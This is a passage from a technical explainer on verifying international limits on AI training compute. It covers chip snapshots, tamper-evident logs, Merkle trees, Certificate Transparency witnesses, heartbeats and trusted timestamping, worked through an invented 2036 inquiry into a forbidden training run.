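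Infrequent snapshots are enough to detect a forbidden run. Shavit assumes one per chip every ten days on average. At that rate, the forbidden run in the 2036 case would have produced about 290,000 snapshots. If the run had used 40% of the cluster all year, an inspector who examined five chips at random would have had about a 91% chance of finding a snapshot of it from the previous 30 days. A snapshot from before the run passed the limit would not prove a violation, but the operator would still have to explain it.

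Shavit wanted to catch violations within months, so the hashes could stay on the chip until an inspector came. By 2036, the chips would have been scrapped and the hashes lost with them. His alternative suits long-term records better. The chip signs each hash, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and does not resume work until the server acknowledges it.

The unsolved problem was that an operator might forge a second transcript that leads to the same weights but leaves out the forbidden data. Shavit suggested that the operator hand over a hash of the settings and data before training starts, when the operator cannot yet know what weights the chip will record. Providing this hash in advance is harder for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training.

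Training logs can still be forged. *SciCheck* (2026) cites attacks that produce convincing ones for less than the cost of honest training. In its own scheme, a scientist uses one hash per pass through the data to commit to all the checkpoints from that pass. *OVIG* (2026) is meant for customers who pay someone else to train a model. The contractor commits to the entire course of training before it learns which parts a committee will repeat, and it is paid only if all those parts pass. In the prototype in *AIBoMGen* (2026), the signed records and hashes come from the platform that trains the model rather than from the engineer who submits the job. So far the prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images.

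*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update to a model's weights. Each record contains fingerprints of the model before and after the update and of the data used, and the system signs it and links it to the previous record. The system also repeats a random 1% of the updates. If repeating a false update always exposes it, the chance of escaping detection is 99% for someone who falsifies one update and about 5% for someone who falsifies 300. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. In tests on a smaller model, it almost always detected data tampering on a scale that could do real harm. A statistical method that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published in 2023 could not reliably detect undeclared extra data.

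Training the largest model took up to 19% longer than usual and used up to 11% more memory. Shavit warned in 2023 that provers would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one.

The system was built for researchers who want others to trust their results, and it would be weaker against a state. The program that signs the records runs on the trainer's own computer and is protected by code that is deliberately hard to understand. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, change or imitate the program, but an intelligence agency with several years to try might well succeed. The system also covers only the runs that the trainer chooses to record, so it would miss a secret run on the same cluster. Shavit's firmware would take its snapshots whether or not the operator declared the run.

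### Custody of the signing key

A signature is only as trustworthy as the device that made it, so a chip's signing key needs its own custody history, starting before the chip reaches the data centre.

It is safest for the chip to create its private key internally and never release it. If the factory creates the key and loads it onto the chip, someone at the factory could keep a copy. The manufacturer is the natural choice to certify that the matching public key belongs to that chip, but a rival state may not trust the certification, because a government could press its own chipmaker to certify a key for a chip that does not exist.

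Cankaya avoids much of this problem. Each side relies only on processors its own country made, so the verifier could create and certify the key for its own tap. The prover recomputes every hash, so it does not have to trust that key. Both sides also store the hashes as they arrive, so someone who stole the tap's key in 2030 could not use it to replace hashes the inspectorate had held since 2027.

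A chip that keeps its own log depends on a second key, used to approve its system software. Whoever holds this key can approve software that signs false logs. The hardware vendor normally holds it, though Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the authority to a verifier. Chips would also have to reject older approved software that lacks the logging function.

To keep track of the chips themselves, Shavit proposes an international directory that links each chip's unique number to its owner, with updates whenever a chip is sold or damaged. If many chips belonging to one owner disappeared, the verifier would investigate. An inspectorate could add the history of each chip's key to the directory, as in this invented example:

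| Date | Event | Entry in the directory |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | Manufacture | Chip 204417 creates its key; factory inspector records the public key; manufacturer certifies it |
| 2 June 2026 | Delivery | Owner, data centre and server; seal intact |
| 11 January 2027 | Software update | Version 3.1; approved by manufacturer and inspectorate |
| 19 August 2027 | Failure | Last signed log at 04:12 UTC; chip 318860 takes its place, with a new key |
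| 30 September 2027 | Destruction | Inspector checks the number and watches the chip being shredded; certificate revoked |

Recording a chip's failure matters because its old key may still work. An operator that kept the broken chip might repair it or extract the key in private. The operator might also connect a replacement chip that has no logging software. Baker and colleagues suggest that each workload certificate could list every chip in the cluster, so that an inspector could spot an unregistered one.

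A log signed with chip 204417's key and dated October 2027 must be a forgery, because the chip no longer existed then. A log dated July 2027 is harder to judge. The chip may have signed it that month, or someone may have signed it in 2035 with a stolen copy of the key, and the signature would look the same in both cases.

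## How does a log reveal deleted or altered entries?

An inspectorate could tell a chip's genuine log of July 2027 from one forged in 2035 if it had received a hash in 2027 covering everything the chip had logged up to then. The simplest way to make such a hash is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash.

### Hash chains

To add entry 5, the logging software hashes it together with the hash for entry 4. If the operator later alters entry 3, the hash for entry 3 changes, and so does every hash after it. Deleting an entry or swapping two of them has the same effect. The operator can recalculate all the later hashes, so a chain kept only in the data centre can't stop the operator from hiding a change. But if the inspectorate already holds the original hash for entry 5, the recalculated one will not match it.

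Checking a hash chain is slow because the verifier cannot skip links. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that in a log of 80 million events, a proof that one randomly chosen event belongs to the chain takes 40 million hashes on average.

The end of a chain is also easy to cut off. If an operator deletes the last ten of 100 entries, the other 90 still form a perfect chain, and the inspectorate will notice only if it holds a hash from the missing part. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack and note that an intruder would naturally delete the latest entries, since those cover the time just before the break-in. Journald, the logging service in most versions of Linux, has offered a way to seal logs since 2012, but its checking tool failed to detect truncation until Dörre and Ottenhues reported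 the flaw and supplied a fix in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*.

### Keys that change with every entry

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) combines a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine first shares a key with a trusted server. It uses this key to compute a tag for the first entry, and nobody without the key can forge that tag. The machine then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine after entry 1,000 finds only key 1,001. Because the hash function cannot be reversed, the attacker cannot recover the earlier keys or make valid tags for the first 1,000 entries. The server still has the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check every tag.

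Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that once attackers control the machine, they can make it log whatever they want. Schneier and Kelsey also noted that cryptography can reveal missing entries but cannot prevent their deletion, which requires write-once media such as a recordable CD or a paper printout.

The scheme assumes that the machine can be trusted at first. An AI operator under suspicion has controlled its log server from the start and could have kept a copy of the first key. The scheme would suit a sealed electricity meter better. If somebody broke into the meter in 2030, its readings from 2027 would still be safe from forgery.

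Crosby and Wallach instead assumed that the party writing the log might be dishonest from the first entry. They made checking efficient enough that outsiders could do it all the time.

### A Merkle tree of eight compute records

A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes whose single top hash, the root, changes if any entry below it changes. Suppose the operator in the 2036 case writes a log entry every three hours, so eight entries cover one day in March 2027. Entry 3 describes what the 20,000 chips did between 06:00 and 09:00.

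A toy hash function with two-digit results is enough to show how the tree works. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. If the first two entries have the hashes 12 and 45, their combined hash is 51, because 36 + 315 = 351. Combining neighbours again at each level produces this tree:

| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
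|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 83, 27, 61, 9, 50, 74 |
| Pairs | 51, 38, 46, 68 |
| Groups of four | 19, 14 |
| Root | 55 |

That evening, the operator signs a log head, which consists of the root (55) and the log's size (8), and sends it to the inspectorate.

In 2036, the inspectorate asks for entry 3. The operator hands over the entry with an inclusion proof, which is the list of hashes needed to get from that entry to the root, in this case 27, 51 and 14. The inspectorate hashes the entry and gets 83. It combines 83 with 27 to get 38, then 51 with 38 to get 19, then 19 with 14 to get 55, which matches the root from 2027. If the operator had altered the entry so that its hash became 84, the same steps would have given 41, 40 and 18, and 18 doesn't match the root.

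The proof contains three hashes and none of the other seven entries, so the operator can disclose one period of work without revealing the rest of the day.

With the toy function, a forger could find an altered entry with the right hash by trying about a hundred versions. With SHA-256, the search would be hopeless. Real logs also put one marker in front of an entry and a different one in front of a pair of hashes before hashing them. Otherwise someone could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

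### Proving that the log has only grown

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of a log contains everything in an older version, in the same order. Suppose the operator had also sent a log head at 18:00, when the log held six entries. Its root combined the value for the first four entries (19) with the value for the next pair (46) to give 79.

The operator supplies 19, 46 and 68 to connect the two log heads. The inspectorate combines 19 with 46 and gets 79, the old root. It then combines 46 with 68 to get 14, and 19 with 14 to get 55, the new root. Both roots depend on the same 19 and 46, which fix the first six entries, so the inspectorate knows without reading any entries that the operator cannot have changed those six between the two log heads.

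These proofs grow slowly because each doubling of the log adds only one level to the tree. If each of the 20,000 chips wrote its own entry every ten minutes, the log would gain about 1.05 billion entries in a year. A tree with 30 levels has room for 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, entries, so an inclusion proof would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash. A consistency proof would need at most one more hash. The cluster would write about 33 entries per second, far fewer than the 1,750 per second that Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled on a single processor core in 2009.

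Trees can also let the operator destroy old trade secrets. In Crosby and Wallach's design, each entry can carry a flag, such as "keep until 2037", and every hash above a flagged entry carries the flag too. When the operator deletes a group of unflagged entries, it keeps their combined hash, so the rest of the tree still leads to the same root. An inspector can see from the missing flag on that hash that the operator was allowed to delete the group.

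A log reveals tampering only if someone checks it. If an operator knows that nobody will ever check a log head, it can alter the entries that only that log head covers without being detected. Crosby and Wallach note that auditors need not check every log head, as long as the operator cannot predict which ones they will check.

### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers have relied on such logs for years. A browser recognizes a bank's website by its public-key certificate, issued by a company called a certificate authority. If an authority made a mistake or criminals broke into its systems, it could certify an impostor's key, and the bank might never find out.

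*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed putting certificates into public logs built as Merkle trees. An authority submits a certificate, and the log immediately returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. Browsers reject certificates that lack this promise. A bank, for example, or a monitoring service it hires, reads the new entries and looks for certificates in the bank's name that it never requested. Monitors also recalculate the tree's root hash from the entries they download.

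One Certificate Transparency log, Yeti 2024, holds about 1.5 billion entries, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for DigiCert Yeti2024 Log*. The logs have led browsers to stop trusting several certificate authorities, according to Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021).

A compute log would be harder to monitor than a certificate log because the operator would keep most entries secret. Anyone can read a certificate and see which website it names, but an inspectorate would see only the log heads and the entries it had asked for.

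### How one wrong bit ended a log

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitoring service raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. The service had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and calculated their root, which differed from the root the log had signed.

Andrew Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was missing from the tree. The log's operator reported that the entry had shifted by one bit before the log signed the root. Ayer then flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found that changing the last bit of the first byte produced a hash that was in the tree. His message to the industry's mailing list gives both hashes. In hexadecimal, the correct one starts with b7 and the one in the tree starts with b6. He thought a cosmic ray or a similar hardware error was the most likely cause.

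DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have needed either to find a certificate that matched the wrong hash, which nobody can do with SHA-256, or to sign a second root for the same number of entries, which is what a dishonest operator would do. The log became read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. Web users noticed nothing, because browsers require each certificate to carry promises of inclusion from several logs.

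The same accident could cause a crisis between rival states. Cankaya warns that a failed check does not show whether cheating, a cosmic ray or faulty software caused it. The agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but a verifier that accepts every excuse will let cheats pass off violations as accidents. He proposes that both sides agree in advance on a procedure for investigating such faults.

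One test for that procedure comes from Yeti 2022. Altering an entry changes about half of the 256 bits in its hash, so a one-bit difference between hashes suggests that the hash was damaged rather than that someone rewrote the record. The test would not help if the bit had flipped in the entry before the software hashed it.

Spare copies help with such damage. In 2022, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt found 370 corrupted entries in one of its logs and retrieved the correct data from a copy kept by Google, according to its incident report, *Oak 2022* (2022). A compute operator could likewise keep two or three logs on separate machines and send the inspectorate the log head of each.

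Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* (2025) lists 23 log failures since 2016, 16 of them fatal to the log, and attributes only two to cosmic rays. In six cases, all fatal, a log issued a receipt promising to add a certificate but never added it. Logs often accept entries faster than they can add them to the tree, and then lose some. Ayer recommends that a log issue no receipt until it has signed and stored a log head that covers the new entry. The operator of a compute log could adopt the same rule, so that every receipt would prove that its entry had been added.

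### Split views

A log operator creates a split view by showing different versions of one log to different parties. Suppose the operator in the 2036 case keeps two logs. The log it shows the inspectorate records 8,000 chips as idle in March 2027, while the log it shows its national regulator, which subsidizes research, records the same chips as training a model. Each log is a valid Merkle tree that grows only by adding entries. Every inclusion and consistency proof will succeed, because neither body ever sees the other's log heads.

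A log can defeat checks for deleted or altered entries by showing different versions of itself to different clients. The founders of Certificate Transparency wrote in 2013 that comparing roots would expose this. In 2021, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) acknowledged the problem and said that each log had to be treated as a trusted third party until someone built a means of comparing log heads. That trust is unacceptable when the suspect owns the log.

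If the inspectorate and the regulator compare their log heads and find two with the same size but different roots, both validly signed by the same operator, they have proof that the operator signed two histories. The operator may have done so by accident, as in a 2016 case on Ayer's list in which an operator mistakenly used a log's key for a test log as well.

### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that checks and countersigns log heads, so that the people who rely on the log do not all have to find one another to compare them. According to transparency.dev, a website about such logs, a witness signs a new log head only after verifying a consistency proof from the last one it signed. If it has already signed one version of the March 2027 entries, it will refuse to sign the other. The inspectorate and the regulator accept only log heads with enough countersignatures.

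The number of countersignatures a log head should need depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are seven witnesses and a log head needs five countersignatures. Any two groups of five share at least three members, so the operator could create a split view only if at least three witnesses were willing to sign both versions. The log could also keep running if two witnesses were broken. Requiring only three countersignatures would not prevent a split view, because the operator could show one version to three witnesses and the other version to three different ones.

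No agreement has appointed witnesses for compute records. Rival states could share the job unusually easily, because a witness sees only the log's size, its root and the hashes in the consistency proof. Even a hostile government could serve as a witness without learning trade secrets. If chips write entries at a fixed rate, it also couldn't tell from the log's size how busy they are.

The seven witnesses might be the inspectorate, one institute in each of the two rival states, and four in countries that both sides accept. To create a split view, the operator's government would have to win over two witnesses besides its own institute. The rival government could obstruct the log if its institute and two other witnesses withheld their signatures, so the agreement would also have to say what happens when a witness refuses to sign.

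Operators can also act as witnesses for one another. Schneier and Kelsey suggested in 1998 that untrusted machines exchange the latest hashes of their logs and that each record the other's hash in its own log. If a Chinese and an American data centre did this every day, neither could change its past entries without contradicting the hashes in the other's log.

### Witness networks and standards in 2026

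The witness software works, but the networks are young. In 2026, transparency.dev listed several trial witnesses and said its team was still preparing one for regular service. Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs". IPng Networks promises in *Certificate Transparency* to support a test witness until December 2029, with a new key every year. That witness already has both a post-quantum key and a conventional one. An inquiry in 2036 would have to check countersignatures from keys that had been out of use for years, so the inspectorate should save the witnesses' public keys along with the log heads.

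The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). The group has designed a common format for logging signed statements about products, mainly software. A supplier signs a statement and submits it to a log, which adds the statement if it meets the log's admission rules. The supplier then gets a receipt containing an inclusion proof, which anyone can check later without contacting the log. By late 2025, the main design document had reached the final stages of the IETF's approval process. The format would suit an operator's declaration of its chips, which is also a signed statement that somebody may want to check years later.

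Some AI developers already use logs of this kind. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* lists AI model transparency as one use of Trillian, a widely used log program. Such a log can show that a model file is the one its developer published, but it does not record the computing work that produced the model.

### Events that were never entered

A log cannot reveal that an event is missing if nobody entered it. If an operator trains a model in secret and logs nothing about it, the log's Merkle tree will still verify, and every witness will still countersign it.

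Certificate Transparency largely avoids this problem because browsers reject unlogged certificates, which makes them useless to an impostor. Since June 2026, DigiCert has logged all its public certificates, including test certificates, because Google Chrome now requires it. An unlogged training run, by contrast, produces a model that works as well as one from a logged run. Shavit's proposal for chips that stop working until a trusted server acknowledges their latest hash would give operators a similar reason to log everything, but it depends on firmware that the operator cannot replace.

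Without such chips, an inspectorate can make omissions harder to hide. The simplest method is to number every entry from a chip, meter or network tap in sequence, like the counter for workload certificates. A deleted entry then leaves a gap in the numbers, unless it came at the end of the log. If the operator deletes everything after a meter's entry 5,210, the log looks as if the meter recorded nothing more.

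A device can solve that problem by sending heartbeats, which are entries sent at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened. Ma and Tsudik considered this remedy for truncation but thought it wasteful for ordinary computers, which log events at irregular times. Small logs already do something similar. One, written by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, publishes a log head once a day even if it has no new entries, so a longer gap means something is wrong.

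Sending heartbeats would be a small burden for an AI cluster compared with what the inspectorate would gain. If every chip sends one every ten minutes, each missing heartbeat leaves a sixth of a chip-hour unexplained. The forbidden run in the 2036 case took about 69 million chip-hours, so to hide it the operator would have to leave out more than 400 million heartbeats, about 40% of the year's total. Broken chips and cables might explain a few thousand missing heartbeats, but not 400 million.

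If the operator found a way to control what the chips sign, it could instead have them report that they were idle. The log would then be complete but false, which Merkle proofs do not test for. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checking that a log behaves correctly from checking that its entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people often do only some of the checks. The electricity meter would help here, because idle chips use far less power than chips training a model.

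Accounting for total compute catches omissions that leave no gap in the numbering. Crosby and Wallach showed how to attach a value to each entry and combine the values up the tree. In a compute log, each hash could carry the total chip-hours of the entries below it. The 20,000 chips supply 60,000 chip-hours in three hours, so each of the eight entries from March 2027 should account for 60,000, each pair for 120,000 and the root for 480,000. If the root shows only 420,000, the operator has left out work or idle time equal to one entry.

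The hashes cover these sums, so the operator cannot change them later. An inspector who asks for one entry can also check every addition on the path from that entry to the root. The inspector must reject negative numbers, or an operator could add a false entry of minus 60,000 chip-hours to cancel out work it wanted to hide. Separate sums for training, answering users and idle time would show how much of each the operator had declared, though it could still record training under the wrong category.

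Chips in a secret data centre send no heartbeats, and nobody expects any, so only inspections, intelligence or sales records can reveal the chips.

Heartbeats also depend on trustworthy clocks. An operator that controlled its chips' clocks could produce a month of heartbeats in one night, with any timestamps it chose, unless somebody outside the data centre had recorded when each log head arrived.

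## How can the date of a record be proved?

Dating a record means proving that it was created no later than one time and no earlier than another. These two claims need different evidence.

A postmark on a sealed letter supports the claim that the letter existed no later than the date of the stamp, though its author may have written it years before. A photograph of a hostage holding a newspaper supports the claim that the photograph was taken no earlier than the day the paper came out. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) generalizes both methods. To prove that a document existed no later than a given date, its owner uses it to cause an event that other people can observe, such as the publication of its hash. Proving that it was created no earlier than a given date requires the document to report something that nobody could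 have predicted before then.

To fake a month of heartbeats in one night, an operator would need to defeat both kinds of evidence. Heartbeats written afterwards would lack timestamps from the right days, and those written in advance would lack random numbers that nobody had published yet.

A randomness beacon publishes a new random number at fixed intervals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run one that publishes a 512-bit number every minute. The organization behind a beacon might learn the numbers early and pass them to a friendly operator, so some beacons split the work among many organizations. A verifier can also send the operator its own random number, called a challenge. The challenge convinces the verifier, but an outsider can't tell whether the verifier leaked the number in advance. If each side supplies a number and the operator hashes the two together,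 neither side has to trust the other's number.

### Bracketing a checkpoint within one hour

The operator can't prove that its cluster computed a certain checkpoint on the afternoon of 12 March 2027 by adding the beacon's latest number to the checkpoint file and having the hash timestamped. This would date only the combined file, since the operator could have added the number to weights from 2025.

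Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, noted this limit. If time can pass between the creation of a document and its stamping, the stamp shows only that nobody has back-dated the document. The date is fixed in both directions only if stamping is part of creating the document. Their example was a telephone exchange that needs data from the previous call before it can handle the next one. In a training run, the random number could determine the order in which the model sees its training data, as in this invented example:

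| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:59 | Operator sends the inspectorate the hashes of checkpoint 41 and of the next batch of training data |
| 14:00 | Beacon publishes a random number |
| 14:01 | Training resumes, with the data in an order calculated from that number |
| 14:50 | Cluster saves checkpoint 42 |
| 14:58 | Timestamp authority signs the hash of checkpoint 42 |

A verifier later repeats the training from checkpoint 41 with the data in that order. If this produces checkpoint 42, somebody computed it between 14:00 and 14:58. Without the 13:59 hash, the operator might start with an old checkpoint, call it number 42, and work backwards to a number 41 that leads to it.

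The bracket dates only the training done in that hour, so the operator would have to repeat the procedure every hour to date a whole run. At the speed assumed in the 2036 case, 20,000 chips perform about 2.9 × 10^22 operations in an hour, so the forbidden run would need about 3,500 brackets. The bracket also limits how much work the declared chips could have done. If the step from checkpoint 41 to 42 took 10^23 operations, the operator must have used chips it did not declare.

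### What a timestamp authority signs

A timestamp authority is a service that signs a hash together with the time it received it. The usual protocol is RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, wrote for the IETF. It works as follows:

1. The operator hashes the checkpoint and sends the authority the hash and the name of the hash function. It should also send a nonce, which is a large random number that it uses only once.
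2. The authority checks that it recognizes the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It never receives the checkpoint, so it cannot leak the weights.
3. The authority creates a token containing the hash, the time, a serial number, the nonce and a reference to its policy. It signs the token with a key that it uses only for timestamps. The token does not name the operator.
4. The operator checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, and makes sure that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate. A matching nonce shows that the token answers this request and is not a copy of an old reply.

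The token can also state its accuracy. If it gives the time as 14:58:07 with an accuracy of one second, the authority created it between 14:58:06 and 14:58:08. A second token marked 14:58:08 with the same accuracy might be older. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens, a checker can be sure which came first only when the gap between their times is larger than the sum of their accuracies.

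To check the token in 2036, an inspector needs the checkpoint, the token, the authority's certificate and the revocation list. The list shows which certificates the issuer has withdrawn and why. If the issuer withdrew the certificate because the authority retired its key in 2029, the authority's earlier tokens remain valid. If somebody stole the key, the inspector can't trust any token signed with it, because the thief could have written any date. Under RFC 3161, all the tokens are also invalid if the list gives no reason. The authority may no longer exist in 2036, so the operator and the inspectorate should save the certificate and the list while they can.

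Adams and colleagues suggest two precautions against a stolen key. The authority can keep a record of every token it issues, which would expose a forged one, or the user can get a second token from a different authority. ETSI (2025), the European telecommunications standards body, describes a third in its draft rules for authorities. The authority might sign with a key for one year and then destroy it, while the public key stays valid for four years so that people can check the tokens.

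A timestamp would also settle the doubt about the log that chip 204417 appears to have signed in July 2027. If an authority timestamped the signature that month, nobody forged it in 2035 with a stolen key. Adams and colleagues advise getting the timestamp within minutes or hours of signing.

All this assumes that the authority is honest. An authority that wanted to help the operator could put a 2027 date on a token it signed in 2035, and the token would pass every check.

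### Linked timestamps and newspapers

Haber and Stornetta wanted a time-stamping service that could not issue a false date, even deliberately. In their linking scheme, the service numbers its certificates, and each certificate includes data from the one before. The service also tells each client who made the next request.

Suppose that in 2027 the operator's checkpoint is request 5,001 to a timestamping service, and a hospital makes request 5,002. The hospital's certificate then contains the hash of the checkpoint. In 2036, an inspector who doubts the checkpoint's date can ask the hospital for its certificate, then ask the next client, and so on until satisfied. If the service tried in 2035 to backdate a false record to 2027, the record's hash would be missing from the certificate the hospital already held. The service can't give a record a future date either, because the certificate would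 need data from requests that nobody has made yet.

The service could still cheat by inventing the neighbours. Haber and Stornetta conceded that a fake chain would work if it was long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger, and a government could probably create a few hundred false clients. The scheme also needs real clients to keep their certificates. It places a record only between the requests before and after it, so a service with few customers gives imprecise dates.

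Their second scheme needs no central service. The document's hash is used as the seed for a random-number generator that selects witnesses from a public list of members. Each witness signs the hash and the time. To get a false timestamp, a cheat has to keep altering the document until its hash selects only accomplices. If half the members are dishonest and each stamp needs 40 signatures, this takes about 2^40, or a trillion, attempts on average. A computer can make that many attempts, so a real system would need more signatures. It would also need a large membership, which two rival governments and a handful of institutes could not provide.

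To make it harder to invent neighbours, Bayer and colleagues combined the hashes in a Merkle tree and proposed printing each day's root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries would keep the newspaper on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter the copies in all of them. Surety, a company that Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing a weekly hash in *The New York Times* in 1995. The engineer Timothy May (1994) had quoted the developers' plan to complete a new tree more than once a minute and make the roots widely available. To prove the minute as well as the week, a user has to rely on someone having saved those intermediate roots.

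Linked timestamps can work without digital signatures, as Haber and Stornetta pointed out, so a new way to forge signatures would not by itself let anyone back-date a record. A broken hash function would cast doubt on every old timestamp that its holder had not renewed in time.

### Anchoring in a public blockchain

Bitcoin is a public ledger that thousands of computers copy. Competing operators, called miners, add a block of transactions about every ten minutes. Each block contains a time and the hash of the previous block, so Bitcoin works as a linked timestamp that anyone can inspect.

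OpenTimestamps, a free service that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced in 2016, records users' hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. Its servers gather the hashes that arrive each second into a Merkle tree and pass the root to a calendar server, whose operator promises to include it in a Bitcoin transaction. One transaction can cover any number of files. The finished proof lists the hashing steps that lead from the user's file to a block header. *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*, in Bitcoin Magazine, reports that Todd stamped 750 million of the archive's files. According to a talk at the free-software conference SFSCON (2025), dozens of companies use the service.

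The user gets a receipt in about a second, but it is incomplete, and checking it requires the calendar server. After a few hours, the user can download the missing steps and then check the receipt without the server. If an operator forgot to download them in 2027 and the servers closed in 2030, the operator could not connect its checkpoint to the ledger in 2036.

Todd thought Bitcoin block times were very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. To allow for miners who deliberately set their blocks' times too early, Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, proposed taking the latest time in several consecutive blocks and adding two hours. If dishonest miners have 20% of the computing power, the chance that they produce six particular blocks in a row is 0.2^6, or about 1 in 16,000.

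Another developer, Tom Harding, objected that such miners could secretly build a competing chain of blocks, which would give them better odds. Todd agreed that his figures left this out, but replied that a checker with an up-to-date copy of the ledger would reject the competing chain. Miners with more than half of the computing power could still falsify the times, and Todd called that case hopeless.

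A Bitcoin anchor is therefore too coarse for the one-hour bracket. It would be precise enough to show that a training log existed in 2027 and that nobody invented it for the 2036 inquiry.

| Method | Whom the checker has to trust | Precision | If the service disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | The authority and the issuer of its certificate | About a second | Tokens still work if someone saved the certificates and revocation lists |
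| Linked certificates | Enough of the other clients | The gap between neighbouring requests | Checks still work if the clients kept their certificates |
| Hash in a newspaper | The libraries that keep it | A day or a week | The printed hash survives, but the user needs the hashes leading to it |
| Bitcoin anchor | The majority of miners, by computing power | Hours, at worst about a day | Finished proofs work as long as copies of the ledger exist; unfinished ones fail |

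### Two stamped versions of the same day

These methods don't stop a user from stamping two contradictory records. Todd gives the example of a person who disagrees with a colleague about what the colleague wrote in a chat. If the person had known that the difference would matter, they could have stamped both versions at the time. An operator could likewise stamp two logs for March 2027 and, in 2036, produce whichever one suited it. The operator should therefore stamp only log heads that witnesses have countersigned.

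Haber and Stornetta argued that routine time-stamping works best for records that nobody yet has a reason to falsify. A company that stamps all its documents every evening does not know which will later incriminate it, and by the time it finds out, it is too late to change them. Routine stamping would catch an AI developer that drifted over a limit and later wanted to hide it, but not one that planned a forbidden run from the start and had false entries stamped on time.

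### Attacks on clocks

A timestamp is only as accurate as the authority's clock. If the clock runs an hour slow, a checkpoint made at 15:50 is stamped 14:50, and the claim that it was made "no later than" 14:50 is false. A fast clock is less dangerous for this kind of claim, because if a checkpoint made at 14:50 is stamped 15:50, the claim is still true but less precise. An attacker who delays a timestamp request likewise widens the range of possible times without making it false.

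The January 2025 draft from ETSI, which became a final standard that July, requires a timestamping authority to keep its clock within one second of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time. The authority must be able to trace its time to a national laboratory that contributes to UTC. It must also protect the clock against tampering, including radio interference and electrical shocks, and log every synchronization. If the clock drifts or jumps too far, the authority must stop issuing timestamps.

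The operator of a data centre could feed a false time to an inspectorate's meter inside it. Many computers set their clocks over the internet with the Network Time Protocol, which in its basic form does not authenticate messages, so the operator, who owns the cables, could alter the time on its way to the meter. A newer extension, Network Time Security, authenticates the messages, but the operator could still delay them. The meter could use satellite signals instead, but these are weak, and a transmitter on the operator's roof could overpower them with false ones.

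A sealed meter can use an ordinary quartz clock to guard against false time corrections. A clock accurate to ten parts per million gains or loses less than a second a day, or about five minutes a year, so the meter can accept small corrections and reject one of an hour. An attacker could still shift the clock by a fraction of a second each day, but the inspectorate would notice the drift if it recorded when each heartbeat reached its own office.

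### The legal presumption in the European Union

A court may have no expert who can judge whether a timestamp is reliable. The European Union's eIDAS regulation, its law on electronic identification and trust services, addresses this by giving special legal weight to qualified timestamps, which come from providers that a national supervisor has approved. Courts must presume that a qualified timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data it covers have not changed, so anyone who disputes it has to produce evidence. A court can't reject other electronic timestamps merely because they are electronic or unqualified, but the party relying on them gets no such presumption.

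The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) sets the technical requirements. A provider that follows them is presumed to meet the law's requirements. The technical requirements adapt the ETSI standards and include support for the RFC 3161 protocol over an encrypted web connection. The provider must keep its signing key in a certified device, scan its network for weaknesses every quarter and have someone try to break in every year. The rules accept devices certified only under the US standard, FIPS 140-3, until the end of 2030.

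eIDAS gives a similar presumption to qualified electronic ledgers, covering the order of their entries and their integrity. Approved providers have to create and manage such a ledger, which excludes Bitcoin. In the checkpoint example, a qualified timestamp would establish 14:58 as the latest time but would not help with 14:00.

### Rival states without a shared authority

A presumption of this kind works between parties that accept the same supervisors. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept the same ones, because either government could order an authority on its territory to sign a false time.

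One way to prove a record's date is to send its hash to several timestamping authorities. Suppose there are five, one in each of the two rival states and three other countries, and both sides assume that no more than two would lie. The stamps on a record read 13:10, 14:58:07, 14:58:08, 14:58:09 and 16:40. The parties should use the third-earliest, 14:58:08. At least one of the first three stamps must come from an honest authority, so the record existed by then. The 13:10 and 16:40 stamps need an explanation, but under this rule they can't make the record look older than it is.

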